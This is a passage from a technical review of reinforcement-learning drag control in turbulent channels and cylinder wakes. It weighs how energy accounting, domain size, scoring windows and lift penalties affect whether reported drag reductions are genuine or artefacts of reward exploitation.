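The wall velocity's amplitude limits how large the omitted pressure power could be, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The actuation power of 0.0099 that Policy-DRIFT counts implies a wall-velocity standard deviation of at most $0.27u_\tau$. To cancel a 49% saving, about 7.6 in wall units, the wall pressure would need a standard deviation of at least 28. That is very unlikely, because the pressures in Tonti and Vinuesa's channel rarely go beyond ±30. Policy-DRIFT therefore almost certainly saves power, though by an unknown amount. For the policy trained on wall friction, the same calculation gives a required standard deviation of only about 7, which is too low to rule out a net loss.

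Another policy in the same study suggests that even a flawed penalty on amplitude can improve training. Mahajan and colleagues trained it on drag reduction minus their energy term. It reached 42.9% drag reduction, slightly more than the policy trained on wall friction alone, and its energy measure was about 60 times lower.

The 49% drag reduction is also partly due to the size of the channel. Mahajan and colleagues tested their controllers in the minimal channel they used for training, where opposition control reaches 35.2%, compared with about 23% in the larger channels. The 49% is an average over six starting flows with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so its 6-point lead over the policy trained with the energy charge is only about half a standard deviation.

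## Wall controllers scored over short windows and in small domains

Most learned wall controllers train in the minimal channel in which Policy-DRIFT reached 49%. An energy account cannot correct for the channel's small size, because pumping power and wall power can both be accurate for a small box of fluid but wrong for a larger channel. Likewise, a measurement that is accurate over a short time can be wrong over a longer one. Cavallazzi and colleagues ran into both problems with a single family of controllers in their July 2026 paper on gradient-free learning.

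### From the training box to a larger channel

The starting policy was trained in a minimal channel, where it reduced drag by 24% to 27%. Its drag reduction fell to 19.0% when it was run unchanged in a channel with sixteen times the wall area. The Reynolds number, grid spacing, patch size and time between actions were the same in both channels. An earlier version of the paper gives 17.4% for the larger channel and identifies the policy as the repaired controller from *Drag reduction or reward hacking?*, so the 17% reported there probably also comes from the larger channel.

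The large channel is 1,922 wall units long and 576 wide. The training box is a quarter as long and a quarter as wide, about 480 by 144. The slow streaks near the wall lie about 100 wall units apart, so the box holds one streak and the large channel holds five or six. Both domains are periodic, so fluid leaving through one side re-enters through the opposite side, and the single streak in the box has only copies of itself for neighbours. In the uncontrolled large channel, the streaks' energy peaks at a wavelength of about 700 wall units along the flow, but no wave longer than 480 fits in the box. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* reports that its policy's drag reduction fell from 43% to 30% in a similar move to a larger channel, and suggests that its agents did worse because they had never experienced streaks interacting.

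A small box can also inflate the score by letting the turbulence die out. In a large channel, if the controller suppresses the vortices in one place, vortices from nearby regions spread into the gap and restart the cycle. A box with one streak has no nearby regions, so once that streak is gone the flow can relaminarise, or become smooth, and the pressure gradient drops to its laminar value. The drag reduction at this Reynolds number is then 74%, regardless of how good the controller is. Even a short laminar spell raises the average. If a controller reduces drag by 20% while the flow is turbulent, and the flow has laminar friction for a tenth of the time, the reported figure is 25.4%.

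Training in the small box explains only part of the loss on transfer. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* reports that opposition control, which involves no training, reduced drag by 26% in the minimal channel but by only 20% in the larger one. That is a relative loss of 23%, compared with 30% for the learned policy in the same study and 21% to 30% for the policy of Cavallazzi and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the older study also gives 25.7% for opposition control in a validation run with the same sensing height. Still, it suggests that a learned controller can lose a fifth of its drag reduction on transfer even if it learned nothing specific to the box.

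### Refinement in the large channel

Gradient-based training directly in the large channel would take roughly 300 to 1,000 episodes, one after another, and Cavallazzi and colleagues say that it tends to settle on a weak policy or a saturated one. They instead refined the transferred policy with an evolution strategy, a search method that needs only a score for each complete episode. If $m$ is the current list of the policy's 48,833 parameters, each generation draws 12 random directions $\xi_k$ and tries a small step both ways along each, giving 24 candidates $m \pm \sigma\xi_k$ with $\sigma = 0.02$. Every candidate controls the flow for one episode. The search then moves $m$ along

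$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\nu_k^{+}-\nu_k^{-}\right)\xi_k,$$

where $n = 12$ and $\nu_k^{\pm}$ are the ranks of the two candidates within the generation, shifted so that all the ranks average zero. Directions in which the forward step outranked the backward step pull $m$ forward. Because only the order of the scores counts, one freak score can't dominate the update.

Eight generations, or 192 episodes, took 19 hours on one graphics processor. They raised drag reduction in the large channel from 19.0% to 25.7%, above the 22.5% that opposition control achieved. Most of the gain came in the first generation, which suggests the transferred policy was slightly mistuned for the larger flow. A policy that depended on a peculiarity of the box would probably have needed a longer search.

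The 25.7% still has the same weakness as the original 24% to 27%, because each was measured on the domain where the policy was optimised. Cavallazzi and colleagues recommend carrying out the last stage of optimisation on the domain where the controller will be judged. This removes the mismatch between training and evaluation but doesn't show how the controller would perform in a third channel. Its performance at other Reynolds numbers is also unknown. They expect controllers that act on the near-wall cycle to do worse as the Reynolds number rises, because the motions responsible for friction move away from the wall.

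### A compliant wall that failed in a longer box

An older study shows that a transfer can go much worse. In *Evolutionary optimization of an anisotropic compliant surface for turbulent friction drag reduction*, Fukagata, Kern and colleagues (2008) simulated a channel with compliant walls, which are flexible surfaces that move under the pressure and friction of the flow. Springs and inclined rigid arms held the surface, so any movement away from the wall also carried it along the wall. They used an evolutionary search to tune five properties, including stiffness and the angle of the arms, and tested about 1,000 designs, each in two simulations with different starting flows.

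The two best designs reduced drag by 8.3% and 7.0%. When Fukagata and colleagues doubled the length of the box and kept everything else the same, both designs increased drag. They write that drag doubled, but they also give a reduction rate of about −200%, which would mean it tripled.

In the original box, the wall moved as a wave travelling downstream, with a wavelength of about 330 wall units, the length of the box. In the doubled box, the wavelength was about 660, again the full length. A wave in a periodic box has to fit a whole number of times, so the search had tuned the wall for a wave whose length was set by the simulated box. The longer wave moved the wall much more, with the typical displacement for the better design rising from 3.7 to 6.5 wall units, and the resulting velocities generated turbulence. The exact size of the drag increase is doubtful because the model ignores changes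 in the wall's shape, which Fukagata and colleagues consider safe only below about 5 units.

An energy account would not have revealed this failure. A passive wall has no power supply and its dampers only remove energy, so the 8% saving could not have come from power supplied by the wall. The averages also covered a long period, 6,000 wall time units (one wall time unit is $\nu/u_\tau^2$). The saving was real in the short box, but a flexible coating for a surface 330 wall units long has no practical use, and on a longer surface the optimised design was worse than a rigid wall. This is exploitation by the definition used here, although the optimiser tuned a material rather than a policy. By contrast, the learned controller of Cavallazzi and colleagues still reduced drag after its transfer.

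### Scores over 30 and 100 time units

The scoring window is the simulated time over which a policy is scored. Cavallazzi and colleagues used a window of 29.75 time units for their refinement, where one unit is the time the average flow takes to travel one half-channel height. They scored each candidate on drag reduction minus penalties for large, abrupt or unbalanced actuation. In an appendix, they repeated the search with the same starting policy, population and number of generations, but scored each candidate on net energy saving alone. They then ran the selected candidate from each search for 100 time units.

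| | Search with penalties | Search on net saving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Score over 29.75 time units | 0.243 | 0.286 |
| Drag reduction over 100 time units | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Wall power, as a share of uncontrolled pumping power | 0.17% | 0.51% |
| Net energy saving over 100 time units | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Momentum residual | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The unpenalised search, on net saving, looks clearly better than the penalised one over the short window, but its lead disappears over the long one. Part of the lead came from comparing different measures. The 0.286 is a net saving, while the 0.243 is a 25.8% drag reduction minus about 0.015 in penalties. Cavallazzi and colleagues describe the penalised candidate as rising from 0.243 to 0.259 over the longer run, but this mixes the same two measures. Its drag reduction hardly changed, from 25.8% to 26.1%. The unpenalised candidate did fall, by 2.8 points.

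They attribute the difference to wall power, which was three times as high for the unpenalised candidate. This explains the last reversal in the table, where the extra wall power subtracts about 0.3 points and turns a lead of 0.2 points in drag reduction into a deficit of 0.1 in net saving. Wall power can't explain the fall from 28.6% to 25.8%, because the candidate's entire wall power accounts for only half a point. If the drag reduction had been 26.3% in both windows, the fluid would have had to do work on the actuators during the short one, at more than four times the rate at which the actuators later did work on the fluid. The drag reduction was therefore almost certainly higher in the short window.

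One possible reason is that the flow had not settled. With the uncontrolled friction velocity of 0.064, a window of 29.75 time units is

$$29.75 \times 0.064 \times 180 \approx 343$$

wall time units, long enough for about 70 actions. *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* puts the typical transient after a controller is switched on at about 500, and Tonti and Vinuesa discard the first 500 before they compute any statistics. If scoring starts when control does, the whole window falls within a period that other groups throw away. A transient need not favour the controller, either. The policy in the older study increased drag sharply at first, so a short enough window would have made it look harmful.

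Short averaging windows have given misleading results for compliant walls before. Fukagata and colleagues recount that Endo and Himeno found a 2.7% drag reduction for an isotropic flexible wall, averaging over the first 1,000 wall time units. Xu, Rempfer and Lumley simulated a similar wall, averaged from 500 to 3,000 units, found no clear reduction, and concluded that the earlier saving was a transient. The longer run of Cavallazzi and colleagues lasts about 1,150 wall time units, little more than Endo and Himeno's window. That is probably enough to establish a saving of roughly 26%, about ten times Endo and Himeno's, but establishing small differences between controllers takes a longer run.

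Selection could also account for some of the fall. A search that keeps the candidate with the best noisy score tends to keep a lucky one. Among 24 equally good candidates, the best score is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Tonti and Vinuesa's policies varied by about 2 points between starting flows. If scores in the short window had a standard deviation of even 1.5 points, luck alone could produce a fall of nearly 3. The penalised search selected its candidate under the same conditions and its drag reduction did not fall, but this is only weak evidence against luck as the full explanation because each search was run once.

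### What the momentum residual measures

The last row of the table checks whether the simulated forces balance. Adding up all the forces along the channel, per unit area of wall, gives

$$\rho H\frac{dU_b}{dt} = fH - \tau_w,$$

where $f$ is the pump's force per unit volume and $\tau_w$ is here the friction on the controlled wall. The pump keeps the flow rate constant, so the left side is zero and the pump's push must equal the friction. Blowing and suction add no term, because the fluid crossing the wall has no velocity along it. The residual is the mismatch that remains in the measured averages, as a percentage.

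Cavallazzi and colleagues report the residual without a formula, and its meaning depends on how they computed it. If they compared the pump's push with the friction, an exact simulation would give zero at every instant for any controller, however wasteful. A mismatch would then indicate numerical error or averages built from too few samples. They may instead have checked the balance at each height in the channel, where the total shear stress should fall linearly from the wall to the centre. The stress follows that line only when averaged over a long time, so a mismatch could also mean that the flow was still changing.

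They take the unpenalised candidate's larger residual as consistent with actuation that carries large-scale structure. This is plausible, since large, slow structures make averages converge slowly. But neither version of the check detects power entering through the wall, so a controller that wasted energy could pass with a residual of zero.

The residual is more useful as an estimate of error. If it is a percentage of the controlled friction, which is about 74% of the uncontrolled value, then 3.9% corresponds to 2.9 percentage points of drag reduction and 1.5% to 1.1 points. The net savings of 25.8% and 25.9% are therefore indistinguishable. The refined controller's headline figure of 25.7% also differs from the 26.1% in the table by 0.4 points, four times the gap between the two net savings.

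### A verdict on the unpenalised controller

When Cavallazzi and colleagues optimised net saving alone, the resulting controller saved about a quarter of the power needed to drive the flow, after subtracting the power used for actuation. Their numbers don't support their harsh judgement that this approach "does not produce a usable controller". Under the test of Laidlaw and colleagues, the result does not count as reward exploitation, because the controller does better than either possible reference policy, no control or the transferred policy from which the search started.

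The short-window score was about a tenth too high, so it overstated the controller's success. Over 100 time units, the same controller saves 25.8%, which is a genuine success in this channel. The tripled wall power doesn't change that, because it is still small.

The stronger objection is that the controller's actuation organises into a large-scale travelling pattern, which Cavallazzi and colleagues regard as a forcing rather than a response to the flow. A forcing is acceptable if the objective is to save power, and a travelling wave that needs no sensors might even be easier to build. But the pattern may depend on the length of the channel, as the compliant wall's did, and that should worry a designer. Running both policies unchanged in a channel of another length would test this. If only the penalised policy kept its saving there, that would support the penalties much more strongly than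 a difference of 0.1 points does.

### Training on penalties and judging by energy

The two searches provide less evidence about energy-based rewards than they seem to. Wall power accounts for only 0.2 to 0.5 points for these controllers, so searching for net saving is nearly the same as searching for drag reduction. In practice, the difference between the two runs is whether the penalties are present.

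Cavallazzi and colleagues defend their choice of penalties with a related argument. Near their starting policy, wall power is small compared with pumping power, and its estimate over 30 time units is noisy, so it gives the search little guidance. The penalties depend only on the actions, so even a short window gives accurate values for them. Because the penalties don't include pressure, the researchers still measure wall power when they evaluate a controller.

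*Drag reduction or reward hacking?*, from the same group a month earlier, included true wall power in the reward. The two positions are compatible because the searches start from different policies. Wall power is a large term for the wasteful controllers in the June paper, so including it in the reward can steer training away from them. The July search starts from a policy that has already been corrected this way and uses almost no power for actuation, so the power term has little left to correct and smoothness matters more. Someone training from random parameters would have reason to use both power and smoothness.

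### Checks on the mechanism

Cavallazzi and colleagues also examine how their controllers change the flow. Such checks can reveal that a policy depends on the simulation domain or the scoring window even when its score looks normal, but they do not replace the energy accounting.

The friction identity from the previous section splits wall friction into a laminar part and a part due to eddies. Plotting the eddy part against distance from the wall shows where a controller reduces drag. For opposition control and both learned controllers, the eddies carry less momentum throughout the buffer layer (roughly 5 to 30 wall units from the wall) and above it. This confirms that the fall in pressure gradient corresponds to a real change in the turbulence. However, the identity has no term for power, so it holds even for a controller that wastes energy.

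Eddy stress at a single height can be misleading even about drag. At the height of the sensors, with all flows on the same scale, the refined controller reduces the eddy stress by about 70% and opposition control reduces it by about 56%, but their drag reductions differ by less than 4 points. At the wall, Fukagata and colleagues' compliant surface made the eddy stress negative both in the design that reduced drag by 8.3% and in another that raised it by 10.7%.

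Another check compares the distribution of actions with the permitted limits. Almost none of the refined controller's actions lie at the limit. The plotted values are the network's raw outputs, before smoothing and before the subtraction that makes blowing and suction cancel, so they describe the policy better than the actuation applied at the wall. Saturated actuation is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove exploitation. The wall-friction policy of Tonti and Vinuesa ran close to its limit and still had a higher net saving than opposition control. The nonlinear policies in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag* switch abruptly between strong blowing and strong suction. They reduce drag by up to 37%, against 23% for opposition control, but whether this is worthwhile depends on wall power, which can't be determined from the shape of the distribution.

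Waves sized to the computational box are a more specific symptom. An earlier version of the July paper describes degenerate policies that collapsed into standing waves of this kind. To rule this out for the refined controller, Cavallazzi and colleagues average the actuation along the flow and show that the result does not lock into a fixed pattern across the channel. But this average would erase a wave that alternates along the flow, with its crests across the channel, like the one on the compliant wall. The spectra and snapshots of the flow help, because they show long streaks breaking into shorter pieces and energy moving to smaller scales under the refined controller. Changing the length of the box is a better test, because the wavelength of a wave that depends on the box will change too. A wave alone does not show that a policy is exploiting the box. The policy in *Deep reinforcement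 learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* used a travelling wave to weaken the streak in its minimal channel, and it still beat opposition control in the larger one.

The remaining check is whether the actions depend on what the policy senses. Cavallazzi and colleagues sort moments by the local velocity fluctuations along the flow and away from the wall, then plot the average action for each combination. The refined controller responds mainly to the fluctuation along the flow. Its correlation with that fluctuation is 0.5 to 0.6, two to four times its correlation with the motion away from the wall. Before refinement, the policy acted more like a weak form of opposition control. The change makes physical sense, because other researchers had already derived control laws of the new type from theory.

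A correlation of this kind cannot show that feedback causes the drag reduction. Blowing and suction alter the flow above the wall, so a fixed wave that ignored the sensors could imprint itself on the streaks and correlate with them. Cavallazzi and colleagues claim only a spatial relationship. Open-loop replay would test the role of feedback more directly. The experimenter records the actions during live control, then runs the same sequence again without sensor feedback. *Using reinforcement learning to probe the role of feedback in skill acquisition* (2025) provides a physical setting for this approach, a spinning cylinder in a water channel. In a simulation, the replay has to begin from a different flow, since the original starting point would reproduce the original run. If the drag reduction disappears, the policy depended on sensor feedback. If it remains, the policy is acting as a forcing,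 and whether it saves energy still depends on the energy account.

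## Flow past a cylinder: less drag at the cost of lift and control effort

A controller in a channel can lower the drag by using power at the wall. On a free-standing body, a controller can also push the wake to one side, which lowers the drag but puts a steady sideways force on the body. Researchers encountered this problem in the first study to apply deep reinforcement learning to flow control, which used a circular cylinder. Later studies still use the penalty they introduced to discourage it.

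### Vortex shedding and the paired jets

The behaviour of the flow depends on the Reynolds number, $Re = UD/\nu$, where $U$ is the average speed of the stream, $D$ is the cylinder's diameter and $\nu$ is the kinematic viscosity. At $Re = 100$ the wake doesn't stay symmetric. Vortices break away from the two sides in turn, a process called vortex shedding. The force across the stream reverses with each vortex, and the force along the stream pulses twice per cycle. Engineers call the force across the stream lift, whichever way it points. Dividing drag $F_D$ and lift $F_L$ (per unit length of cylinder) by the same reference force gives the two coefficients

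$$C_D = \frac{F_D}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho U^2 D}, \qquad C_L = \frac{F_L}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho U^2 D}.$$

In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained Through Deep Reinforcement Learning Discover Control Strategies*, Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018) gave an agent control of two small jets at the top and bottom of a simulated cylinder at $Re = 100$. When one jet blows, the other sucks in the same amount, so the pair adds no fluid. Both jets act at right angles to the stream, so they can't work as thrusters. The agent chose the jet strength from velocities measured at 151 points around the cylinder and in its wake.

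### The strategy that the lift penalty was meant to block

Their reward combines the two coefficients:

$$r = -\langle C_D\rangle_T - 0.2\,\bigl|\langle C_L\rangle_T\bigr|,$$

where the brackets denote an average over one shedding cycle. Later studies usually add the uncontrolled drag $C_{D,0}$, so that the reward reads as a drag saving minus a weight $w$ times the absolute lift. The added constant does not affect which policy scores best.

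Rabault and colleagues included the lift term to prevent what they call cheating. Without it, the agent cut drag by up to about 18%, depending on the set-up, but produced a large lift. Rabault and Kuhnle (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach*, show what the jets do in this case. From some moment on, they blow in one direction at full strength, the wake becomes lopsided, and faster flow over the top of the cylinder creates a large average lift. (They also raised the limit on jet strength to make the effect easier to see.)

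With the penalty, the drag coefficient fell by 8%, from 3.205 to 2.95. To measure how much drag the shedding caused, Rabault and colleagues simulated only the upper half of the flow, with a line of symmetry through the cylinder so that vortices could not alternate. This gave a drag coefficient of 2.93. Removing the shedding completely would therefore reduce drag by 8.6%, and the controller achieved about 93% of that reduction.

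An 18% reduction would bring the drag coefficient down to about 2.63, well below its value without vortex shedding. Calming the wake can't lower drag that far, so most of the reduction must come from deflecting the wake to one side. In this channel, a drag reduction far above 8.6% is therefore a warning sign, even if nobody has measured the lift.

The same numbers roughly indicate how large the weight $w$ must be. The blocked strategy reduces the drag coefficient by about 0.32 more than the 8% controller does, so the penalty outweighs this advantage only if the average lift coefficient exceeds $0.32/w$. This threshold is 1.6 for a weight of 0.2, 3.2 for 0.1, and 0.32 for 1. For comparison, the uncontrolled lift coefficient peaks at about 1.

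The averaging period matters as much as the weight. The 2018 penalty averages lift over a whole shedding cycle, so the oscillations cancel and it penalizes only the steady sideways force of a bent wake. Lift fluctuations still fell by a factor of 5.7, because calming the wake also lowers drag, which the reward favors. Rabault and Kuhnle raised the weight to 1 and averaged over a single action, about a tenth of a cycle, which penalizes oscillations too. With their formula, a lift coefficient that swings smoothly between −1 and 1 gives an average penalty of about 0.64, compared with zero under the 2018 formula.

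### A smooth reward curve with the jets at their limits

A lift penalty does not always prevent the problem. In *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jia and Xu (2026) trained controllers in a similar two-dimensional channel at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400, with the jets at five different positions. They compared four training configurations at $Re = 400$ with the jets 15° upstream of the top and bottom of the cylinder.

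| | Reward | What the agent observes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | drag saving minus weighted lift | current sensor readings | forces keep oscillating |
| A2 | same as A1, with different training settings | current sensor readings | drag falls, lift rises to its maximum, jets sit at their limits |
| A3 | adds a penalty on fluctuations | current sensor readings | forces keep oscillating |
| A4 | same as A3 | a history of sensor readings | steady forces and weak jets |

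The reward converged smoothly in A1, A2 and A3, so nothing looked wrong in the learning curves. Jia and Xu call A2 a "shortcut". It is a clear case of reward exploitation if the objective is to reduce drag while suppressing lift and using little jet flow. A1 and A3 are different. They do not fully stabilise the wake, but a wake that still oscillates can be an improvement if it is calmer than the uncontrolled one.

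A2 used the same reward as A1 and differed only in its training settings: how strongly the algorithm encourages exploration, how far it lets the policy move in one update, and how much data it samples for each update. The same settings did not produce the shortcut at $Re = 200$. Inspecting a reward function is therefore not enough to predict whether training will exploit it.

A2's policy may use the shortcut because the weight on lift was too small, which let the shortcut earn more reward than A1's policy. Alternatively, training may have got stuck at a poor solution that earned less. A1 and A2 share a reward function, so comparing the levels at which their reward curves flatten would show which explanation is right. Jia and Xu favour the first and call for a better reward and constraints on extreme actions.

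Their new reward, used in A3 and A4, is

$$r = C_{D,0} - \bar{C}_D - \omega_1\,|\bar{C}_L| - \omega_2\,(\sigma_{C_D} + \sigma_{C_L}),$$

where the bars denote sliding averages and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations over one shedding period. The last term makes an oscillating wake expensive. It does little against A2's shortcut, because a large but constant lift has a standard deviation of zero. Only the $\omega_1$ term charges for that. Neither version of the reward charges for jet flow, although low energy use is one of the stated objectives.

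The difference between A3 and A4 is easier to interpret. Both use the new, stricter reward, but only A4 receives past sensor readings. Without them, the agent could not learn to satisfy that reward. Neither case combines the old reward with past readings, but Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested that combination at $Re = 100$ in *Dynamic feature-based deep reinforcement learning for flow control of circular cylinder*. With four pressure sensors on the cylinder, their controller reduced drag by 8% when it received past readings and by 6.4% when it received only current ones. Past readings therefore help even without a change to the reward, at least at that Reynolds number.

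### Two jet positions and more than one winner

With both changes, Jia and Xu reduce drag by 34% at $Re = 400$ and suppress 99% of the lift fluctuations. One of their unimproved controllers reduced drag by 37%, so it would rank higher on drag alone. Its jets were at position J2, 15° downstream of the top and bottom of the cylinder. The next table compares this J2 controller with the unimproved controller at J4, the position used in A1 to A4.

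| Measure at $Re = 400$ | J2 | J4 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag reduction | 37% | 33% | J2 |
| Average lift coefficient | 0.05 | 0.15 | J2 |
| Average jet flow | 0.02 | 0.06 | J2 |
| Reduction in lift amplitude | 65% | 87% | J4 |
| Standard deviation of lift coefficient | 1.07 | 0.36 | J4 |
| Standard deviation of drag coefficient | 0.08 | 0.02 | J4 |
| Standard deviation of jet flow | 1.18 | 0.17 | J4 |

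J2 does better than J4 on every average but worse on every measure of fluctuation. In the two rows on jet flow, the average is misleading because J2's jets alternate between strong blowing and strong suction, which cancel out. The root-mean-square flow, which counts both directions, is about 1.18 for J2 and 0.18 for J4. If the two signals had the same shape, the kinetic energy that J2's jets put into the fluid would be roughly 280 times as large as J4's, since it scales with the cube of the velocity. Jia and Xu give J4's energy consumption as 6%, which matches its average flow, but the figure would be 18% by root-mean-square flow.

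A combined score doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the score is the average drag coefficient (1.96 for J2 and 2.08 for J4) plus a weight times the standard deviation of lift, with lower scores better. At a weight of 0.1, J2 scores 2.07 and J4 scores 2.12, so J2 wins. At 0.2 the scores are 2.17 and 2.15, and J4 wins. The order changes at

$$w = \frac{2.08 - 1.96}{1.07 - 0.36} \approx 0.17.$$

Published studies use both 0.1 and 0.2. If the score uses average lift instead, as the whole-cycle penalty does, J2 wins at any weight.

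Jia and Xu suspect J2 of sacrificing lift stability for drag and compare it to the cheating that Rabault and colleagues described. Judged by the forces alone, the comparison is too harsh. J2 reduces drag and keeps the lift amplitude at about a third of its uncontrolled value, whereas the blocked strategy created a large lift that wasn't there before. J2's weakness is its jet effort, and judging that properly requires knowing its net energy saving. The J4 controller is said to stabilise the flow effectively in the comparison of jet positions, but what appears to be the same controller, relabelled A1, is counted as a failure because its forces still oscillate.

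The opposite trade-off can also occur. In *Stability-guided reinforcement learning control of confined side-by-side cylinder wakes* (2026), a controller trained on the basic reward reduced lift fluctuations while average lift grew. A fair comparison needs both the average and the fluctuation, because either figure alone would miss one of these changes.

Loose wording can make even a single measure misleading. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that their method's drag coefficient is 25% lower than that of the version without memory. Their method reduces drag by 8%, and the version without memory reduces it by 6.4%. The reduction is therefore 25% larger, but the drag itself is only about 1.7% lower.

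### Jets that fade to nothing

Choosing a weight matters less when one controller does well on every measure. The strongest example is *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, whose best agent stopped the shedding behind a square body at $Re = 100$ and then let its jets fade. The study compares each controlled flow with the steady flow that would exist without shedding. As in the 2018 work, simulating half of the domain gives the drag of that flow, $C_{D,b}$. The score is the share of the possible saving that the controller achieves:

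$$\eta = \frac{C_{D,0} - C_D}{C_{D,0} - C_{D,b}} \times 100\%.$$

The drag coefficient is about 1.45 without control and 1.236 in the steady flow, so stopping the shedding can reduce drag by at most about 15%. With pressure sensors in the wake, the agent achieved 102% of that reduction. The extra 2% is a difference of 0.004 in drag coefficient, small enough to be numerical error. With sensors only on the back of the body, an agent without memory achieved 56%, and its jets kept oscillating. Giving the agent about two shedding periods of past readings and actions raised this to 97%.

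Once the jets are nearly idle, the agent has little left to exploit. The steady flow satisfies the equations of motion without any jets, so its low drag doesn't depend on power from the actuators. Its lift is zero by symmetry, and both lift and drag are constant. The study tried one reward based on power and another based on drag and lift, each in an averaged and an instantaneous version. Agents reached the steady flow under all four, with scores near 100%, so the result is unlikely to come from a flaw in one of the formulas.

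A short scoring window can't explain the result either. The agent with surface sensors and memory held the flow near the steady state for 400 time units, twice the length of a training episode. That run started from a different flow than the main test.

The test requires both low drag and idle jets because neither is enough alone. The lopsided wake in the 2018 channel has low drag but would score about 210%, and a score far above 100% means that the controller is doing something other than stopping the shedding. An overcautious agent also leaves its jets idle. The operator cannot remove the jets even after they have faded, because the steady flow is unstable. When Rabault and colleagues switched off the small corrections that remained, shedding quickly returned.

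A pass applies only to the conditions tested. The square-body controllers still achieved at least 65% of the possible drag reduction at Reynolds numbers within 20% of the training value. At $Re = 150$, this share fell to 74% with wake sensors and 42% with surface sensors and memory.

The test is often unavailable. The reference flow comes from simulating half the domain, which works only if the body and the stream are symmetric and can't be done in a laboratory experiment. Some successful controllers also never stop using their jets. The square-body study describes earlier work at $Re = 2{,}000$ in which the controller used rapid pulses to make the flow leave the surface farther downstream. Such a controller may save energy, but showing that it does requires accounting for all the power the jets use.

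The test can be applied to Jia and Xu's result at their lowest Reynolds number, $Re = 100$. Their drag coefficient of 2.96 gives a score of 89% when compared with the values of 3.205 and 2.93 from the almost identical 2018 channel. At $Re = 400$ the comparison would need a new half-domain simulation. Even then it would show only that the controller had stopped two-dimensional shedding, and real wakes at that Reynolds number are three-dimensional. *Towards Active Flow Control Strategies Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Montalà, Font and colleagues, 2024) cites drag reductions at $Re = 400$ of 38.7% from a two-dimensional study and 15.1% from a three-dimensional one. The set-ups also differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to make any two-dimensional figure at this Reynolds number doubtful as a prediction for a real cylinder.

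### Is the lift penalty just another proxy?

The lift penalty is arguably also a proxy with an arbitrary weight. The weights in use differ by up to a factor of ten. *DRLinFluids* (2022) and Wang and colleagues use 0.1, Montalà and colleagues use 0.3, and FluidGym, the benchmark in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, uses 1. *DRLinFluids* justifies its weight as a way to keep the drag and lift terms at the same order of magnitude. This is a sensible way to help an algorithm learn, but the resulting weight doesn't reflect how much harm lift does.

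The weight also affects what the agent learns. In the simulation by Montalà and colleagues, the lift term improved during training while the drag reduction shrank slightly, and they point out that changing the weight would change the final objective. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, warns that modest changes in such weights can produce qualitatively different actuation. A lift penalty also doesn't guarantee low lift. One agent in *Active flow control for three-dimensional cylinders through deep reinforcement learning* (2023) greatly reduced drag at $Re = 400$ but introduced a lift bias, although its reward penalised lift.

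As a guard against a lopsided wake, though, the penalty is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose the jets have a small constant bias $\delta$. By symmetry, a bias in either direction changes the drag equally, so the drag saving can grow only as $a\delta^2$. Lift reverses with the direction of the bias, so its size grows as $b\delta$. With a penalty on average lift, the net gain is

$$a\delta^2 - w\,b\,\delta,$$

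which is negative for any small bias, whatever the weight, as long as the weight is positive. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), which keeps a weight of 0.2 for a rotating cylinder, relies on this property: constant rotation brings no first-order improvement, so the controller has to respond to the phase of the shedding. The weight matters only for large biases, which start to pay when $\delta$ exceeds $wb/a$, if the quadratic estimate still holds there. A limit on jet strength below that value would block the strategy completely. Above it, an honest solution and a lopsided one can exist side by side, and which of them training finds may depend on its settings, as it perhaps did in A2.

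The square-body study uses the net power saving as its main reward, which removes the need for the weight. This reward is better if the objective is to save energy, but it does not directly penalize lift. The study estimates jet power from the cube of the jet velocity, which is even smaller than $\delta^2$ when the bias is small. If bending the wake lowers the drag of a square body as it does for a circular cylinder, a small bias could therefore increase the reward, although the trained agents did not settle on one. The power estimate also omits the work done against pressure, as does the cubic penalty in channel flow.

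The objection therefore holds for scores but does not rule out using the penalty in training. Evaluation doesn't need a weight, because researchers can report drag, average lift, lift fluctuations and jet power separately. Where these conflict, designers can set lift limits based on the sideways force the structure can bear. Jia and Xu come close to this by defining optimal control as low drag, near-zero lift fluctuations, no shedding and little energy use together, though they give no numerical thresholds. With a numerical limit, A2 would fail if its lift exceeded the limit, however much drag it saved. The choice between J2 and J4, whose lift amplitudes are 1.17 and 0.44, would depend on the application. If the structure can tolerate only 0.8, J2 is ruled out, but if it can tolerate 1.5, designers can choose between them based on drag and jet power.

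## Drag control in water channels and wind tunnels

An experiment avoids the disagreement between two- and three-dimensional simulations, because real water and air follow the correct physics. It can also be much faster. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations*, towed a cylinder through a water tank and scored each run over about 28 cycles of vortex shedding. Each run took three to four minutes, including the reset. In their simulation of the same flow, an episode covered a quarter of one cycle and took over an hour on 64 processor cores.

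An agent can exploit a flawed reward in a physical experiment as well as in simulation. If the reward omits the power that a motor uses, for example, the agent can waste power in either setting. Experiments also add measurement problems. The agent maximises a sensor reading, which may respond to something other than drag, such as vibration from the motor it controls. Water temperature, water level and the sensor's zero point can also drift over hours of training, so a policy may seem to improve when only the baseline has moved.

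### A spinning cylinder in a tabletop channel

In *Using reinforcement learning to probe the role of feedback in skill acquisition*, Antonio Terpin and Raffaello D'Andrea trained agents in a water channel that fits inside a 90-litre aquarium. Water flows at 0.12 m/s past a cylinder 4.2 cm across, which gives a Reynolds number of about 5,000 and a chaotic wake. A motor can spin the cylinder in either direction, with a surface speed of up to 0.33 m/s, nearly three times the speed of the stream. A camera follows tracer particles in the water, and software uses the images to map the water's velocity behind the cylinder in real time.

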